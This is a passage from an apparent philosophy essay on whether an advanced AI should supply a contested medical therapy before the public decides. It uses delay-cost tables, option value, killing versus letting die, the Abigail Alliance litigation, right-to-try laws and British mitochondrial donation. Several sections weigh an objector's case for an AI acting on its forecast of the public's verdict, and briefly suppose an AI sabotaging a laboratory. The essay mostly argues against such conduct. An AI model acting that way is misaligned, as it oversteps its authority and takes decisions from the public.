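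The answer depends most on how many lives the therapy saves and how likely it is to be flawed. The table varies these two and keeps the other values as before. A negative number means waiting saves more lives than it loses.

| Lives saved a year if every patient took it | 5% chance of a flaw | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32,500 | 20,000 | −5,000 |
| 50,000 | 10,000 | −2,500 | −27,500 |
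| 25,000 | −1,250 | −13,750 | −38,750 |

Waiting is still a loss if the benefit is halved or the chance of a flaw is doubled, but it becomes the better choice if both happen. A drug like Vioxx, which millions of people took for a mild complaint, belongs near the bottom of the table. At the top are cures for diseases that kill nearly everyone who has them, where only a high chance of disaster would justify a year's wait.

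Lower uptake, by contrast, would shrink the loss without turning it into a gain. If only a quarter of patients took the therapy, both the lives saved and the number of people exposed to the flaw would halve, and the loss would fall to 16,250. Deliberation may itself affect uptake. If a public decision persuaded another tenth of patients to accept the therapy, it would save about 9,000 more lives a year, after allowing for the chance of refusal. That would make up for a loss of 32,500 in less than four years.

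### Option value

The 12,500 lives that waiting saves in the invented case are the option value of waiting, which is also why the agency in Carpenter's model keeps reviewing a promising drug. The economists Arrow and Fisher worked out this idea for land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They showed that uncertainty about environmental damage can reduce an activity's net benefit enough to justify restricting it.

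Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model in its simplest form. The owner of a piece of land can develop it now, or preserve it and choose again later. Development is permanent, and by the later date the owner will know what each use is worth. Let *B*₀ be the later benefit of preserving the land and *B*₁ that of developing it. The option value is

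*E*[max(*B*₀, *B*₁)] − max(*E*[*B*₀], *E*[*B*₁]),

where *E* means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The left-hand part is what the owner gets by learning first and then choosing, and the right-hand part is what they get by choosing on today's averages. The difference is never negative, because someone who knows more can always make the choice they would have made in ignorance. The result does not depend on a dislike of risk.

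The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives figures for a forest that could be preserved or cleared for farmland. Preserving it yields 320 in total if its plants prove valuable and 60 if they prove ordinary. Waiting and then clearing it yields 140 in either case. If the two outcomes are equally likely, an owner who waits and then chooses gets 320 or 140, an average of 230. An owner who commits today to preserving the forest forever gets 320 or 60, an average of 190. The option value is the difference, 40, and clearing the forest immediately is worthwhile only if it yields more than 230, rather than more than 190.

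Waiting is worth more when a decision is irreversible, because acting now removes the later choice. If the owner could restore a cleared forest at no cost, they could farm it now and still preserve it when the news arrived. In *Medical technology adoption, uncertainty, and irreversibilities* (2010), Graff Zivin and Neidell give the example of an antibiotic that may breed resistance in a patient and so rule out treating that patient later with the same drug or a related one. Doctors can stop prescribing a pill, but a therapy that alters genes people pass on to their children would be hard to reverse. If the AI could stop the invented therapy after the first signs of harm, so that the flaw killed 50,000 people instead of 500,000, waiting would save only 1,250 lives on average.

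According to Fisher, waiting has option value only if the decision-maker learns something by waiting and can still act on it. A debate that cannot change the outcome fails the second condition, however much people learn from it. An objector can argue that the therapy case fails the first condition because the AI already knows both the therapy's effects and the public's verdict. That is right if the forecast is certain. If there is a 10 percent chance that the public will refuse, there is still something to learn, and its value depends on how bad it would be to supply a therapy that the public would have refused.

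Irreversibility can count against waiting as well as for it, because the people who die during a delay cannot be brought back. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) shows how much the irreversibility of delay can matter. In its example, a government is considering whether to spend $2 billion that it cannot get back on a policy to end emissions of a pollutant. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year. In ten years the government will learn whether that figure will fall to $10 or rise to $30, which are equally likely.

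An ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours acting now, since the benefits come to $2.5 billion. Waiting ten years is better still, by $87 million, because the government may learn that the policy is not worth paying for. This assumes that 2 percent of the pollutant clears each year. If only 1 percent clears, the damage from waiting lasts longer, and acting now is better by $162 million. Deaths resemble a pollutant that never clears, and in that case the same formula would favour acting now by $535 million.

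Pindyck also finds that the value of waiting depends only on the outcome in which the government would regret having acted. When he changes the possible damage to $0 or $40, which leaves the average the same, waiting becomes better by $506 million. For a therapy, this means a small chance of a terrible flaw can justify more delay than a larger chance of a modest one. The objector can answer that someone has to name the flaw and say how waiting would expose it, because otherwise people could delay any therapy indefinitely by imagining a worse disaster.

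*The option value of delay in health technology assessment* (2008) compares three choices for a new treatment: adopting it without further trials, delaying it while trials continue, and adopting it while they continue. If adoption is irreversible, delay is better than adoption without trials only when the new evidence is worth more than it costs, including the cost to patients who go untreated. If adoption is reversible, adopting the treatment while trials continue may be the best choice, though less often when reversal is expensive.

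It is harder to judge whether a decision can be reversed in practice. In *Uncertainty, Evidence and Irrecoverable Costs*, Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2011) studied when NICE, the British advisory body, should approve a treatment outright and when it should restrict the treatment to patients in research. They point out that some research is impossible once a treatment is in general use. They also report that NICE could not credibly threaten to withdraw approval just because nobody had done the research it had asked for. Makena stayed on the American market for four years after failing its trial. An AI might promise to stop supplying a therapy if the public refused it, but by then patients might already depend on the therapy.

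Few studies have measured option value outside finance, and their results differ. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than how one valued the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to learn for a year before committing was worth over three-quarters of what respondents would pay for the improvement. We can infer little about medicine from either result, but they are reason enough to estimate the option value of a particular delay instead of assuming that it is large or negligible.

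### Lives, life-years and discounting

So far every death has counted the same, but Mulligan values each COVID-19 death by the years lost. People who died of COVID-19 lost an average of 4.1 years, adjusted for poor health and discounted, compared with 19.1 years remaining for the general population. He therefore multiplies $9.8 million, the value of an American life, by 4.1/19.1 to get $2.1 million per death. Without this adjustment, the lives lost to a six-month delay would be worth $2.2 trillion instead of $0.47 trillion.

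There is a good case for counting years of life lost rather than lives lost. Medicine can only postpone death, and a therapy that postpones it by forty years does more for a patient than one that postpones it by a month. But counting years gives old and disabled people less protection than others, and many people think the state owes each citizen's life equal concern. The choice between the two units is a moral one, and it can reverse the conclusion about a delay.

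Suppose the hypothetical therapy is preventive, so many healthy people take it to prevent a few deaths. The people it saves are old and gain five years each, while the flaw would kill younger users who had twenty years left. Waiting then loses 45,000 × 5 = 225,000 life-years and saves 12,500 × 20 = 250,000. Waiting is therefore slightly better when we count life-years, even though acting now would save more lives.

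Discounting raises a similar problem. If the flaw killed people twenty years after treatment, a discount rate of 3 percent would reduce those 12,500 deaths to the equivalent of about 6,900, and the net loss from waiting would rise to 38,100. Applied to years of life, the same rate makes forty years worth about 23 and ten years worth about 8.5, so saving a young patient counts for less than three times as much as saving an old one, instead of four times. A person who dies in twenty years loses just as much as one who dies today at the same age, which is a strong reason not to discount the deaths themselves. One common reason for discounting is that people may not live to enjoy a later benefit. This doesn't apply when deaths are counted separately, so Bostrom excludes it from his discount rate.

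A delay postpones the expense of a therapy as well as its benefits, but it saves only the interest that the unspent money can earn in the meantime. If vaccinating 250 million people costs $800 per person, a six-month delay at 10 percent annual interest saves $10 billion, about a hundredth of Mulligan's middle estimate of what the delay would cost.

### Who pays and who decides

A total of lives lost also doesn't show who dies and who is saved. In the invented case, waiting leads to the deaths of 45,000 of today's patients and spares 12,500 other people, mostly those who would have taken the therapy later and are saved by a discovery. Claxton and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in drug appraisal, between giving patients access now and gathering evidence that will help future patients. If a patient has a claim to treatment that the needs of later patients cannot simply cancel, the net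 figure of 32,500 is not a full account of the loss.

Most citizens who deliberate are in neither group. If one voter in a hundred has the disease, the other ninety-nine can prolong the debate at no risk to themselves. They may still decide well, but their willingness to wait doesn't show that waiting does little harm. Letting only the patients decide would have the opposite problem when a treatment affects other people. Patients who take an antibiotic get most of the benefit, but the resistant bacteria it breeds can spread to people who never took it.

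### When the benefit is in dispute

In all these sums, each patient the therapy saves is counted as a gain. But the society is deliberating because some citizens deny that supplying the therapy is a gain. If the therapy destroys one human embryo for every patient it saves, a supporter who thinks embryos have no moral standing counts one life gained per patient, while an opponent who thinks an embryo matters as much as a patient also counts one life lost.

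Their two ledgers for the invented case are

Supporter: 45,000 − 12,500 = 32,500

Opponent: 45,000 − 45,000 − 12,500 = −12,500.

They agree about every medical fact, but one finds that waiting loses 32,500 lives and the other that it saves 12,500. Anyone who uses the supporter's number has already decided the question the public was going to debate, so an objector cannot then cite the result to show that holding the debate loses too many lives.

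The correction for refusal hides the same problem. Multiplying by 90 percent gives no weight to the patients who would have lived if the AI had supplied a therapy the public would have refused. Someone who thinks such a refusal would be a mistake should count these patients, which raises the net loss to 37,500. If they instead think overriding the refusal would be as bad as saving the patients would be good, they should subtract the patients a second time, which lowers the net loss to 27,500.

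Drug economists have faced a milder version of this difficulty. Mulligan thinks that perhaps Peltzman's greatest challenge was estimating how many of the drugs that never appeared would have been ineffective. Peltzman relied mainly on what buyers did. Mulligan prefers to study generic drugs, the copies that other companies may sell once a patent expires, because years of use have already shown whether they work. In 2015 the median generic took 42 months to win approval. According to FDA figures, generics were 6 percent cheaper than the original drug when only one generic was on the market and 48 percent cheaper when there were two. Hardly anyone disputes that cheaper copies of a proven drug are a benefit, so the cost of delaying them is comparatively easy to count.

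Buyers' choices cannot settle the dispute over the embryo. A patient's willingness to pay a great deal for the therapy shows how much the patient values it, which the opponent never doubted.

The objector's best reply is to value the therapy as the public eventually would. If the AI predicts that citizens will judge the therapy permissible after three years of argument, then by their own later standards the delay will have caused a loss of 32,500 lives. This reply is consistent, but if the AI is wrong about the verdict, its count of the harm will be wrong too, possibly even about whether waiting does harm or good. Whether to count the public's right to decide as well is a separate question.

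One can at least calculate how serious the moral objection would have to be. Let *w* be the wrong done in saving each patient, measured as a fraction of a death. Waiting is better if

45,000(1 − *w*) < 12,500,

that is, if *w* is more than about 0.72. This does not tell anyone what *w* is, and a poll cannot reveal it, since 40 percent of citizens may oppose the therapy without there being a 40 percent chance that they are right. But it gives both sides something definite to argue about. People who find the therapy merely distasteful will seldom claim that using it to save a patient is nearly three-quarters as bad as letting someone die. People who believe it kills a human being will claim more.

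## Whether forgone benefits can outweigh legitimacy

In the invented case, waiting three years for the public to decide loses 32,500 lives on balance. This figure doesn't account for legitimacy. A citizen who sees nothing wrong with the therapy can still object that the AI had no right to supply it before the public had decided. Whether 32,500 lives are enough to answer that objection depends on whether legitimacy is a weight, a constraint, or a constraint with a threshold.

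### Weight, constraint or threshold

If legitimacy is a *weight*, it is one good among others, and a large enough benefit outweighs it. Premise 4 of the objection treats it this way. On this view, the AI in the invented case should wait only if a public decision is worth more than 32,500 lives. Divided among 250 million adults, that loss is an average extra risk of death of about 1 in 7,700, or about $1,270 each at the $9.8 million that Mulligan uses for an American life. Some people would pay that much for a say in whether to allow a therapy that destroys human embryos, but hardly anyone would for a say in whether to allow a new ulcer drug.

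Critics of this view can reply that a right to decide is supposed to settle who weighs the costs and benefits. A surgeon who operates on a patient who refused cannot defend himself by showing that the expected benefit outweighed the value of respecting the refusal. Someone also has to decide how much legitimacy should count against lives saved. If the AI decides this, it has already taken over much of the decision that belonged to the public.

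If legitimacy is an absolute *constraint*, the AI may never supply a contested option before the public has authorised it, whatever people lose by waiting. It would have to wait in the invented case, and even if the loss were 32 million lives. Few people will accept this. If an epidemic would kill most voters before they could vote, waiting would leave few people to exercise the authority the rule is meant to protect. An absolute rule is also hard to apply under uncertainty, because almost anything an AI does might turn out to be something the public wanted to decide. If a 1 percent chance of this is enough to forbid an action, the AI can do very little. If it isn't, the rule's defender has to say what chance is enough, and is then weighing the public's right against other things.

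A constraint with a *threshold* requires the AI to wait unless the loss from waiting is large enough. In the invented case, the AI would wait if the threshold were 50,000 lives but not if it were 20,000. This fits how people think about emergencies. A fire brigade may break down a door without the owner's permission, but a decorator may not, even if he is sure the owner will like the result.

Any threshold looks arbitrary, though. If it is 50,000 deaths, one more death can turn a forbidden act into a permitted one. The answer can also depend on how one groups the decisions. If an AI had two therapies like the invented one, waiting would lose 32,500 lives for each. The AI would have to withhold both if it decided on them separately, but it could supply them as a package, because the combined loss would be 65,000.

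In a single choice, a threshold of 50,000 lives and a weight of 50,000 lives give the same answer. They can give different answers when one breach of the public's right would prevent others. Suppose the AI could stop five other AIs from each supplying a therapy without authority by doing so once itself. If legitimacy is a weight, the AI should supply the therapy, since one breach is better than five. If legitimacy is a constraint, with or without a threshold, the AI has to respect the public's right itself, even if other AIs then breach it.

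The threshold seems the most defensible of the three, because most people think some emergencies justify acting first and small gains do not. The number is arbitrary, but that matters less if the public chooses it. Speed limits and voting ages are arbitrary too, and people accept them because a legislature set them. An AI that chose its own threshold and judged for itself whether the loss had passed it would face the same complaint as one that set the exchange rate.

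### Killing and letting die

A threshold measured in lives also requires a view about how much each death counts. Under Premise 3, a benefit forgone counts as fully as a harm caused, so a death from waiting too long for a therapy counts the same as a death from the therapy itself. This conflicts with most people's moral beliefs. In *Responsibility and Regulation*, a chapter of her book *Pharmaceutical Freedom*, the philosopher Jessica Flanigan (2018) borrows an example from Frances Kamm. Most of us would judge someone who killed a person to save $1,000 far more harshly than someone who kept $1,000 that a charity could have used to save lives.

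The difference between killing and letting die is hard to define. Flanigan rejects the suggestion that a killer starts a deadly sequence of events, while someone who lets a person die only fails to stop one. One counterexample is a nurse who deliberately stops feeding helpless patients, and so kills them by doing nothing. A driver who doesn't brake as the car rolls towards a crowded crossing kills in the same way.

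She bases the distinction on rights and responsibility instead. A *negative right* is a right that others not do something to you, such as harm you, and a *positive right* is a right to their help. Killing violates a negative right, letting die at most a positive one, and violating negative rights is generally worse. She gives three reasons for keeping the two apart:

- Warren Quinn argued that without the distinction, each person's body would be at the disposal of the community's cost-benefit analysis. If harming you reduced suffering overall, morality would require it.
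- Samuel Scheffler argued that holding particular people responsible for anything presupposes a difference between what they do and what they allow.
- A morality without the distinction would be unfair to people who happen to be well placed to save others, since it would blame them for every death they could have prevented.

Defenders of cautious drug approval can appeal to the distinction between killing and letting die. An official who approves a lethal drug seems to take part in killing, while one who delays a good drug seems only to let people die. Flanigan accepts the distinction but thinks delay is closer to killing than approval is.

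### Officials who stand in the way

Flanigan imagines six patients dying of a disease. They ask Mark to bring them a little-known drug that is expected to kill one in six people who take it and cure another one in six. Gloria delays him on the way, and all six die, including Peter, whom the drug would have cured. In another version, Gloria only confirms that the drug is as risky as Mark says. The patients take it, Peter recovers, Patty dies of the drug, and the other four die of the disease.

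According to Flanigan, Gloria kills Peter in the first version because she forcibly stops someone who is willing to save him. In the second version, Mark does not wrong Patty, because she knew the risk and consented to it. Drug regulators act like Gloria in the first version. Patients can consent to taking a dangerous drug, but nobody asks them to consent to the ban. Flanigan compares these regulators to a government that takes over the food supply and rations it so badly that people starve, which most of us would call killing even if the government had not wanted anyone to die.

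If she is right, premise 3 is too weak for patients whom an agency has blocked. In the invented case, the hidden flaw would cause 12,500 expected deaths, but the supplier would not have wronged those patients if they had known about the risk. Officials who enforced a compulsory wait would have killed the 45,000 people who died because of it. The deaths the wait prevented could not justify those killings, just as a hospital could not justify killing one patient for organs that would save five.

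The argument depends on patients having a right to the drug. In Cato Unbound's *Respect Patients' Choices to Self-Medicate* (2017), Flanigan defends rights to buy and use unapproved treatments, prohibited drugs and medicines without a prescription. She points out that the law lets people do other dangerous things, such as climbing mountains without ropes and working as commercial fishermen. On The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, she argues that if a doctor may not override a very ill patient's refusal of treatment, officials may not override the same patient's decision to try a treatment.

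This parallel is weaker than it looks. *On Flanigan's Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2022), a reply to *Pharmaceutical Freedom*, argues that one can coherently accept informed consent and still deny a right to self-medicate. For example, one could say that a patient who refuses treatment wants others to leave them alone, while a patient who wants a drug needs someone else to make and sell it. Flanigan could answer that the seller is willing, so the patient is still asking only that officials not interfere.

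Jonathan Anomaly raises a broader difficulty in his review of the book, also titled *Pharmaceutical Freedom*. Under any set of rules, some people live who would otherwise have died and others die who would otherwise have lived, so by the same reasoning officials who enforce building codes and traffic laws would also "kill" people. If a system of rules benefits most people most of the time, everyone may have reason to agree to it before knowing who will gain. This reply works well for rules that do benefit nearly everyone, but less well for patients with fatal diseases, who already know that a rule requiring years of trials will do little for them.

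### Whether a cautious AI blocks anyone

Gloria stops a willing supplier. An AI that declines to supply a therapy is in Mark's position, and Mark would not have killed Peter by staying at home. Flanigan's argument therefore counts against a law that forbids AIs to supply a therapy until the public has debated it, because the officials enforcing that law would stop a willing supplier from helping patients. It counts much less against an AI that chooses to wait. A developer that builds an AI to wait is harder to classify, but it resembles a company that chooses not to sell a drug more than an official who bans one.

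Some cautious AIs would still do harm by Flanigan's standard. An AI that sabotaged a laboratory's attempt to make the therapy would be blocking patients. An AI that had replaced all other medical research would arguably be blocking them too, because they would have no other source for the therapy, like the citizens whose government controls the food. Another exception may be an AI that has taken charge of patients, since it may, like the nurse, owe them care that a stranger would not. A nurse owes patients food and ordinary treatment, but it is doubtful that she owes them a therapy whose permissibility their society is still debating.

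The reasons for distinguishing killing from letting die also do not all apply equally to a machine. The appeal to fairness protects people who happen to be able to help from endless demands on their time and money. An AI with no life of its own to lead needs no such protection, so its failure to help may be harder to excuse than a person's. Quinn's reason protects the people the agent would harm, so it applies whether the agent is a person or a machine.

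On the whole, an AI that waits lets people die, whereas an AI that supplies a flawed therapy kills. In the invented case, waiting lets 45,000 people die and prevents an expected 12,500 deaths from the flaw. Since 12,500 is about 28 percent of 45,000, waiting is better if letting someone die is less than about 28 percent as bad as killing. If it is a tenth as bad, waiting is clearly better even without counting legitimacy. The objector's best response is that deaths from the flaw should not count as ordinary killings because the patients consented to a known risk, but patients can consent only to risks to themselves.

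### *Abigail Alliance*

American judges have considered whether blocking a dying patient's access to a drug violates the patient's rights. Abigail Burroughs was 21 and had head and neck cancer when her oncologist suggested cetuximab, then unapproved. She could not get it because it was available only in trials for colon cancer. She died in 2001. The FDA approved the drug for head and neck cancer in 2006, though this does not show that it would have saved her. Her father, Frank, founded the Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs.

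In 2003 the Alliance asked the FDA to let companies sell drugs to terminally ill patients after Phase I, the earliest stage of human trials. Phase I usually involves 20 to 80 people and mainly tests whether a drug is safe enough for larger trials. According to the Alliance, the whole trial process took nearly seven years on average. The FDA answered that the proposal would give almost total weight to early availability and too little to knowing what a drug does. The Alliance sued.

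The Abigail Alliance lost in the trial court but won on appeal, when a D.C. Circuit panel ruled for it two to one in *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2006). Judge Judith Rogers wrote that for most of American history the government had not blocked access to new drugs, and that it had only recently begun to judge whether they worked. She also relied on *Cruzan*, a 1990 case in which the Supreme Court had discussed a patient's right to refuse life-sustaining treatment. In her view, what mattered in both cases was that the patient should decide without government interference.

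The panel treated the right as one that could be overridden, and sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether the FDA's policy was narrowly tailored to serve a compelling public interest. That test is a legal threshold, but it protects an individual's choice against the public rather than the public's choice against an AI.

In *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2007), the full D.C. Circuit reversed the panel's decision by eight votes to two. Judge Thomas Griffith, who had dissented from that decision, wrote for the majority. He found no deeply rooted right to experimental drugs, because colonies and states had regulated drugs since Virginia passed an act in 1736. He wrote that the Alliance, in tracing the history of effectiveness rules, had ignored the older concern with safety. Passing Phase I did not prove a drug safe. Later trials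 of milrinone, a drug for heart failure, had found 28 percent more deaths among patients who took it.

The Alliance had also appealed to three common-law doctrines, and the majority rejected each of them:

- *Necessity* can excuse breaking the law to avoid a greater evil, but not when the legislature has already weighed the two evils, as Congress had when it restricted experimental drugs.
- A person who *interferes with a rescue* is liable for preventing necessary aid, but nobody had shown that these drugs were necessary or even safe.
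- *Self-defence* permits reasonable force against an attacker, and taking an unproven drug is not comparable.

The majority distinguished *Cruzan* much as one can distinguish Flanigan's parallel. Forcing treatment on a patient is battery, and a right to be free of battery does not include a right to obtain a potentially harmful product.

Rogers, now dissenting, accused the majority of confusing what is necessary with what is sufficient. A driver heading for a cliff needs to brake, even if nobody knows whether the car will stop in time. She thought the FDA was interfering with a rescue, which is close to Flanigan's view of Gloria. The Supreme Court site SCOTUSblog observed that the two sides were describing different rights, with the majority considering a right to unproven drugs and the dissenters a right to save one's life.

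Rogers was right that a treatment with poor odds can still be a patient's only chance. But the majority cited an estimate that only 5 percent of cancer drugs entering trials win approval, so most patients the FDA turned away lost a small chance rather than a cure. The Washington Times (2007) quoted Frank Burroughs complaining that the court would not risk a few lives to save hundreds or thousands. That comparison holds only if far more drugs help than harm, which the trials are meant to determine.

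The majority said the "democratic branches" were better suited to balance the risks and benefits, and that the Alliance could take its case to Congress and the FDA. It did not decide that the patients' interests were too small to prevail. It also quoted the Supreme Court's concern that recognising a new constitutional right takes a matter out of public debate. An AI that supplied a contested therapy worldwide would have much the same effect in practice, because the public could still debate the therapy's release but might be unable to undo it.

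### Right to try

The Supreme Court declined to hear the Alliance's appeal, according to the docket on Certpool, so the dispute moved to the legislatures. Most states passed "right-to-try" laws, and in May 2018 President Trump signed a federal one. A patient with a life-threatening illness who has run out of approved treatments and cannot join a trial may now ask a company for a drug that has completed Phase I, without the FDA's permission. This is close to what the Alliance requested fifteen years earlier.

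Companies may refuse, however, and they have reported few uses of the federal law, although its supporters had expected many. Cato Unbound's *The Track Record of Right to Try and Why It Matters* (2017) argued that red tape was why only about 1,200 patients a year managed to apply under the FDA's older scheme for using experimental drugs outside trials, when more than half a million Americans die of cancer each year. The essay was a reply to Klugman, a critic who thought the drug companies were the real barrier.

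The low use since 2018 suggests that Klugman was largely right, though some patients may have preferred the older scheme, which still exists. It also illustrates the difference between blocking and declining, because the law stopped officials from acting like Gloria but did not require anyone to act like Mark.

### One patient's choice and everybody's

Critics of the drug lag defend a choice that a patient such as Abigail Burroughs has already made and an agency forbids. But an AI that acts on a predicted verdict substitutes its forecast for a choice that society has not yet made. Even an accurate forecast would not be the public's own statement of what it wants, because the public has not finished deliberating.

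The objector may answer that the patients in the therapy case have also made their choice, since the AI would treat only those who ask. This is a strong reply when a treatment, such as a cancer drug, affects only the people who take it. But many of the options that an advanced AI might create would also change the lives of people who refused them. If half the population stopped ageing, the other half would live with different pensions, inheritances and careers, and might wait much longer for senior colleagues to retire. Anomaly similarly worries that genetic enhancement could make some people so much more able that they came to regard everyone else as useless.

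Flanigan would let governments restrict antibiotics, because overuse breeds resistant bacteria, and require vaccination, because infections spread. It is not clear how far these exceptions for effects on others extend. *It Only Affects Me* (2022) argues that her reasons for regulating antibiotics would justify regulating many other drugs, including the stop-smoking drug varenicline, if it put other people at risk. If every effect on others gave the public authority, it could veto almost anything, so a defender of waiting has to say how serious the effect must be. Changing how long people live, or what they inherit biologically, would be serious enough by most standards.

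The critics of drug regulation also won most of their victories through politics. AIDS activists pressed the FDA to widen access, drug companies bargained with Congress over fees and deadlines, and patients won the right to try unapproved drugs from legislatures after a court had refused it. The Cato Institute (2026) still asks Congress to end the FDA's power to deny people access to treatments. None of this is a precedent for selling unapproved drugs on the prediction that Congress will agree.

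Flanigan goes further than most critics. In *The Politics of Self-Medication*, another chapter of her book (Flanigan 2018), she argues that patients have a moral right to distribute drugs illegally and that officials should press for reform even if it lacks democratic support. But a patient who smuggles a drug has limited means and the authorities can stop him, whereas an AI that supplied a whole society would leave them much less to decide.

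### Willing individuals and hostile majorities

The objector can argue that a majority may have no legitimate authority over some choices, which is a better answer than claiming that lives outweigh legitimacy. *Position* notes, relatedly, that majorities have endorsed discriminatory norms. If citizens vote to stop a dying patient from taking a drug that affects only the patient, they may be interfering in a choice that was never theirs to make. An AI that helped the patient would then lose no legitimacy, so the objector would not need to show that the patient's years of life outweigh such a loss.

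An objector who relies on individual rights in this way has to drop part of the costs of delay objection. The objection says that the AI should respect a predicted public refusal. But if the public has no authority over the choice, the AI should supply the therapy even when it predicts that the public would refuse. The objector can then no longer claim to be doing what the public would want.

The answer also does not resolve the hardest cases. It will not satisfy citizens who think the therapy kills embryos, and neither will More's rule of letting people make their own trade-offs, because these citizens deny that the therapy affects only the patient.

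The objector can also reply that dying people cannot wait for political reform. Seventeen years passed between Abigail Burroughs's death and the federal right-to-try law. Flanigan describes another patient, Adam Askew, who died of a liver disease in 2008 at seventeen. His doctor had wanted to give him defibrotide, but his symptoms were not severe enough for the trial. A study the next year found that the drug cured 36 percent of younger patients with less severe symptoms.

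This is the objector's strongest argument, and politicians have sometimes been unforgivably slow. But it supports an exception for people who are dying more than a general licence for the AI. Adam's doctor wanted one drug for one patient, and supplying it would not have decided what anyone else could do. An AI could argue for such exceptions, or supply a therapy under them, without treating its forecast of the public's final decision as permission.

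### Häggström's demand for consent

Consent is harder to obtain when an option puts everyone at risk. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing everybody in the car. Häggström complains that the companies building advanced AI are risking eight billion lives and, unlike the driver, have asked almost nobody.

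Häggström does not think AI development needs everyone's permission. In medicine, informed consent lets each patient refuse. If each person on Earth could refuse a technology that affects everyone, one objector could block it, and the technological progress that has made people richer would stop. But the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out that anything less is not really informed consent, because some people cannot opt out. Häggström concludes that the medical model of consent does not fit AI, and asks instead for the collective consent of a well-informed public, given in elections where AI risk is a central issue. He says nothing of the kind exists at present.

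The public would also have to consent to the total risk from all AI models, since accepting a risk once does not mean accepting it again with every release. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest risk of extinction from AI that a person would accept their "Faust parameter", and gives his own as 2 percent. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because the risks add up. If every release carried a 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

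Häggström's *Full speed ahead*, a reply to Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence, asks more specifically for consent from "a solid majority of the world's population". Häggström objects that Bostrom "says not a word about consent" and calls the omission shockingly elitist. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent risk of extinction by AI for a chance of living to a thousand. He cites no survey, so this is itself a prediction of what people would decide, though one that favours waiting.

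The complaint about consent accurately describes Bostrom's paper, which calculates what would lengthen people's lives but does not address who may put them at risk. In his reply to Kulveit, however, Bostrom agreed that the patient should presumably make the final decision. Häggström thinks Bostrom is still responsible for what he chose to publish first, even if the paper states its limits.

His demand applies most strongly to the launch of a superintelligence, which could kill people who wanted nothing to do with it, and less to a therapy that people take by choice. Even if we could forecast very accurately that most people would accept the launch, it would still expose a minority to a risk of death that they had refused. That minority could at least claim the chance to argue and vote before it happened.

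A natural reply is that nobody consented to the status quo either. People did not vote for ageing and cancer, which kill most of them. On this view, if a lack of consent condemns a launch, it should also condemn a decision to leave things as they are. Bostrom makes a related point, though not in terms of consent, when he insists that there is no risk-free baseline and that the choice is between different dangerous paths.

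Häggström could answer that people need consent for what they do to others, and nobody inflicts ageing on anyone. This answer relies on the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. An objector who treats a forgone benefit exactly like a harm can make the reply about the status quo, but cannot then use Flanigan's argument that blocking a patient is worse than failing to help one. If they accept Flanigan's distinction instead, they have to admit that exposing unwilling people to a deadly AI needs more justification than letting them grow old.

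The reply works better against the word "solid". In a simple majority vote between launching and waiting, both options need the same support. If a launch needs 60 percent and gets 55, the 45 percent who prefer to wait decide for everyone, including people who will die of diseases that the AI might have cured. Häggström can defend the higher threshold by arguing that people can repeat a failed vote but cannot undo a launch. But 62 million people die each year, so many who voted for the launch would not live to vote again.

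## How long public deliberation takes and how the wait can be shortened

The three-year wait in the invented case was an assumption. Drug approval does not show whether that length is realistic, because the FDA does not ask the public whether a treatment is morally acceptable. Britain did ask its public this about mitochondrial donation, a form of in-vitro fertilisation (IVF), and official documents give dates for almost every step.

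### Mitochondrial donation in Britain

Mitochondria supply cells with energy and contain a little DNA of their own, which children inherit only from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can damage the heart, brain, muscles and eyes, or kill a young child. In mitochondrial donation, an embryologist moves the mother's nuclear DNA, which carries nearly all her genes, into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria and whose own nuclear DNA has been removed. This is done either before fertilisation or just afterwards, in a version called pronuclear transfer that uses up a second embryo. Either way, the child has DNA from three people, and a daughter can pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children.

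British law did not let clinics place such an embryo in a woman. But in 2008, while scientists were still developing the techniques, Parliament gave ministers the power to permit them later by regulation. According to the Department of Health's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015* (2015), researchers at Newcastle University asked for those regulations in 2010 because they expected to have a treatment ready soon.

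Two inquiries followed, one into the science and one into the ethics. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates British fertility clinics, convened a scientific panel that reported in 2011, 2013 and 2014. The panel never found evidence that the techniques were unsafe, but the HFEA's *Third scientific review of the safety and efficacy* (2014) still listed critical experiments that researchers had to complete before treating anyone.

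The moral inquiry began in January 2012, when ministers asked the HFEA to find out what the public thought. In June the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Novel techniques for the prevention of mitochondrial DNA disorders* (2012) concluded that the techniques would be ethical if researchers adequately proved them safe and effective. Over the rest of the year the HFEA ran deliberative workshops, a representative survey, an open questionnaire, public meetings and a focus group of patients. It found general support, along with worries about safety and the role of the donor. The government then drafted regulations and consulted on them from February to May 2014. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *UK approves regulation on mitochondrial DNA donation* reports that the House of Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128 on 3 February 2015, and the House of Lords by 280 to 48 three weeks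 later.

Patients still could not have the treatment. Researchers published key experiments in early 2016, and on 30 November the panel endorsed cautious use. The HFEA agreed two weeks later and licensed the Newcastle clinic in March 2017. Approving the first two patients took nearly another year, according to BioNews' *Women selected for mitochondrial donation in UK*. In July 2025, *Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease*, by McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, reported eight births.

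### Years of science and years of argument

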